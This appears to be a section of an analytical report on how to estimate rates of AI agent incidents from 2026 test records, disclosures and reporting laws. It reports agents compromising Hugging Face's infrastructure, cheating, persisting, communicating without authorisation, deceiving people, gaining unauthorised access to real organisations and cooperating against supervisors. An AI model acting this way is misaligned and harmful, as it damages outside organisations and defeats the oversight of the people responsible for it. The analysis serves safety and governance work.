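The 8.2% figure also isn't the rate at which agents would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, a combination that the public doesn't get. It chose a hard hacking challenge, and an error in some prompts led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The agents had not been told to avoid deceiving people, and nobody was monitoring them specifically for such behaviour as they worked. AISI also can't yet say when the main agent understood that its actions were real. In some runs, though, an agent behaved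 this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so these conditions don't fully explain the behaviour.

A rate for ordinary use would have to combine many conditions:

deployment rate = Σ (share of runs under a condition × rate under that condition)

AISI measured the rate of misbehavior under one condition. If agents misbehave in 8.2% of runs like AISI's and never in any others, the deployment rate depends on what share of ordinary runs are like AISI's. If one in 100 is, the deployment rate is one in 1,220. If one in 10,000 is, it is one in 122,000. No one has published that share, and agents probably misbehave in some other runs too.

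OpenAI provides some evidence that AI agents are less likely to cause such incidents under ordinary conditions. In a test it built after the Hugging Face attack, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. But even a rate of one in 122,000 would produce about eight incidents a day if the model ran a million times a day.

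### Why so many reports come from testing

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts Anthropic's October disclosure that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The same month, India's cybersecurity agency said that agents had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The Indian Express article *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* quotes an official who identified the developers as OpenAI and Anthropic.

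One explanation is that tests cause such behaviour by giving agents difficult tasks and fewer safeguards. Another is that people look for it in tests, because developers keep detailed test records that they can search later. Both explanations are probably true, and the number of reports can't show how much each contributes.

Victims often don't notice when an AI agent accesses their systems. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that none of the affected Indian organisations had detected the access. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the time it published its findings hadn't noticed either. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but it found them only in late July, so a count of known incidents at the end of June would have missed them all.

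Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* notes that in September the security firm GreyNoise described an AI-run campaign that compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. Criminals directed the campaign, and GreyNoise found it in the outside world. Comparing the 395 victims of this one campaign with the three organisations in Anthropic's review doesn't show that misuse is over a hundred times as common as misalignment, because the two numbers come from different kinds of search and count different things.

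### What incident records need

To estimate likelihood from incident records, we need to know the number of runs in which something could have gone wrong. Anthropic reported that its three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI's share of 8.2% is roughly 1,900 times as high.

Most of that gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, while AISI also counted attempts that failed. Anthropic searched a large collection of different cybersecurity tests, while AISI repeated a single challenge. So the two figures can't be compared without common definitions, even if both have good denominators.

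Researchers also need to agree on what kind of failure they are counting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised they were acting outside their task, so the attack probably counts as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' narrow definition, which requires a system to cause harm knowingly. Anthropic's tests used a prompt stating that the models had no internet access, and the models mostly assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise. Those cases look more like mistakes, although one model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real.

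The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to standardise such terms. It calls an event an incident if an AI system has led to harm and a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. Its public monitor applies these labels to news reports, but the summaries are AI-generated and the OECD doesn't present them as its official views. One entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers all three of Anthropic's incidents. The same events could therefore be counted as one entry, three incidents or six runs.

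The AI Incident Database also accepts reports of near misses, but somebody has to make them public first. OpenAI's warning signs in May and June would have been among the most useful near misses of the year, but outsiders learned most of the details only after the attack. Neither collection records how many systems ran without an incident, so neither can provide a base rate.

Public trackers can also contain unconfirmed claims. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* records an attack on an unnamed company that a security specialist described on television, with a note that no one has independently verified it. Including such cases in a count adds an unknown number of false incidents, but leaving them all out would lose some real ones.

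### Reporting by those with reasons to stay silent

Companies have reasons not to publicise their own failures. Several did so in 2026, but often after someone else had disclosed an incident. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. ATT&CK could draw on reports from many victims and security firms, but the developer of an AI agent may be the only one with a record of what it did.

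Reporting laws could help, but existing ones have gaps. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be.

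From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public will also be able to report suspected incidents, which matters when a developer doesn't want to. By comparison, California allows 15 days, and Illinois will add independent audits, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* explains.

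There is no equivalent federal law. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. The same month, federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents, Hoefer writes. Bills in Congress would make reporting mandatory, but Tam notes in *United States* that they have not yet become law.

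Reporting deadlines will make lists of incidents more complete, but we can't calculate rates from them unless developers also disclose how many runs they searched. The number of reports may well rise in 2027 just because New York requires them. New York will also require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which would be a natural place for the number of runs and near misses.

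### From small incidents to catastrophes

AI catastrophes have no base rate, so it would be useful if small incidents predicted large ones. Industrial safety has a well-known version of this idea. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If the ratio were stable, a factory could estimate its risk of major injuries by counting minor accidents.

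The Hugging Face incident gives this argument some support. The same behaviours (cheating, persistence and unauthorised communication) appeared in May with little effect and in July with much more. OpenAI's review also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during training that contributed to the main model involved. Investigating the notes in May could have prevented the attack. AISI warns that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

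But severe accidents can have different causes from minor ones. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, the company had taken low rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe, though preventing falls does little to prevent explosions. A clean record may also be weak evidence of safety in some AI scenarios. A system like Cotra's Alex would avoid small incidents because they might expose it, and a group using a model to make a pathogen might cause no visible harm until the attack. Small incidents can also make a catastrophe less likely if developers respond to them, as OpenAI did when it restricted internet access and added monitoring.

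An incident is evidence for a scenario only if it is more probable when the scenario is realistic than when it isn't. In an invented example, an analyst gives a 20% probability to the claim that capable agents readily cooperate against their supervisors. The analyst expects an incident like the one at Hugging Face within a year with a probability of 50% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. After the incident, the probability of the claim is

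(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 71%

Suppose the analyst also gives a 20% probability to the claim that advanced systems will secretly plan to take power. If the incident was equally likely whether or not that claim is true, the claim's probability stays at 20%. Another analyst might raise it, thinking that agents which cooperate so readily are also more likely to make such plans. The incident can't settle that disagreement, because the investigators did not examine whether the agents would have gone further.

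Small incidents are the strongest evidence about a severe event when it would need the same steps, but with more capable agents or a more important target. The clearest example is an agent that attacks a power network to complete an unrelated task. The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to test safety methods against that scenario, and to use tasks that agents can't solve, because such tasks seem to provoke this behaviour. The incidents provide almost no evidence about bioweapons or the concentration of power, so they can't show whether an attack by agents should rank above either.
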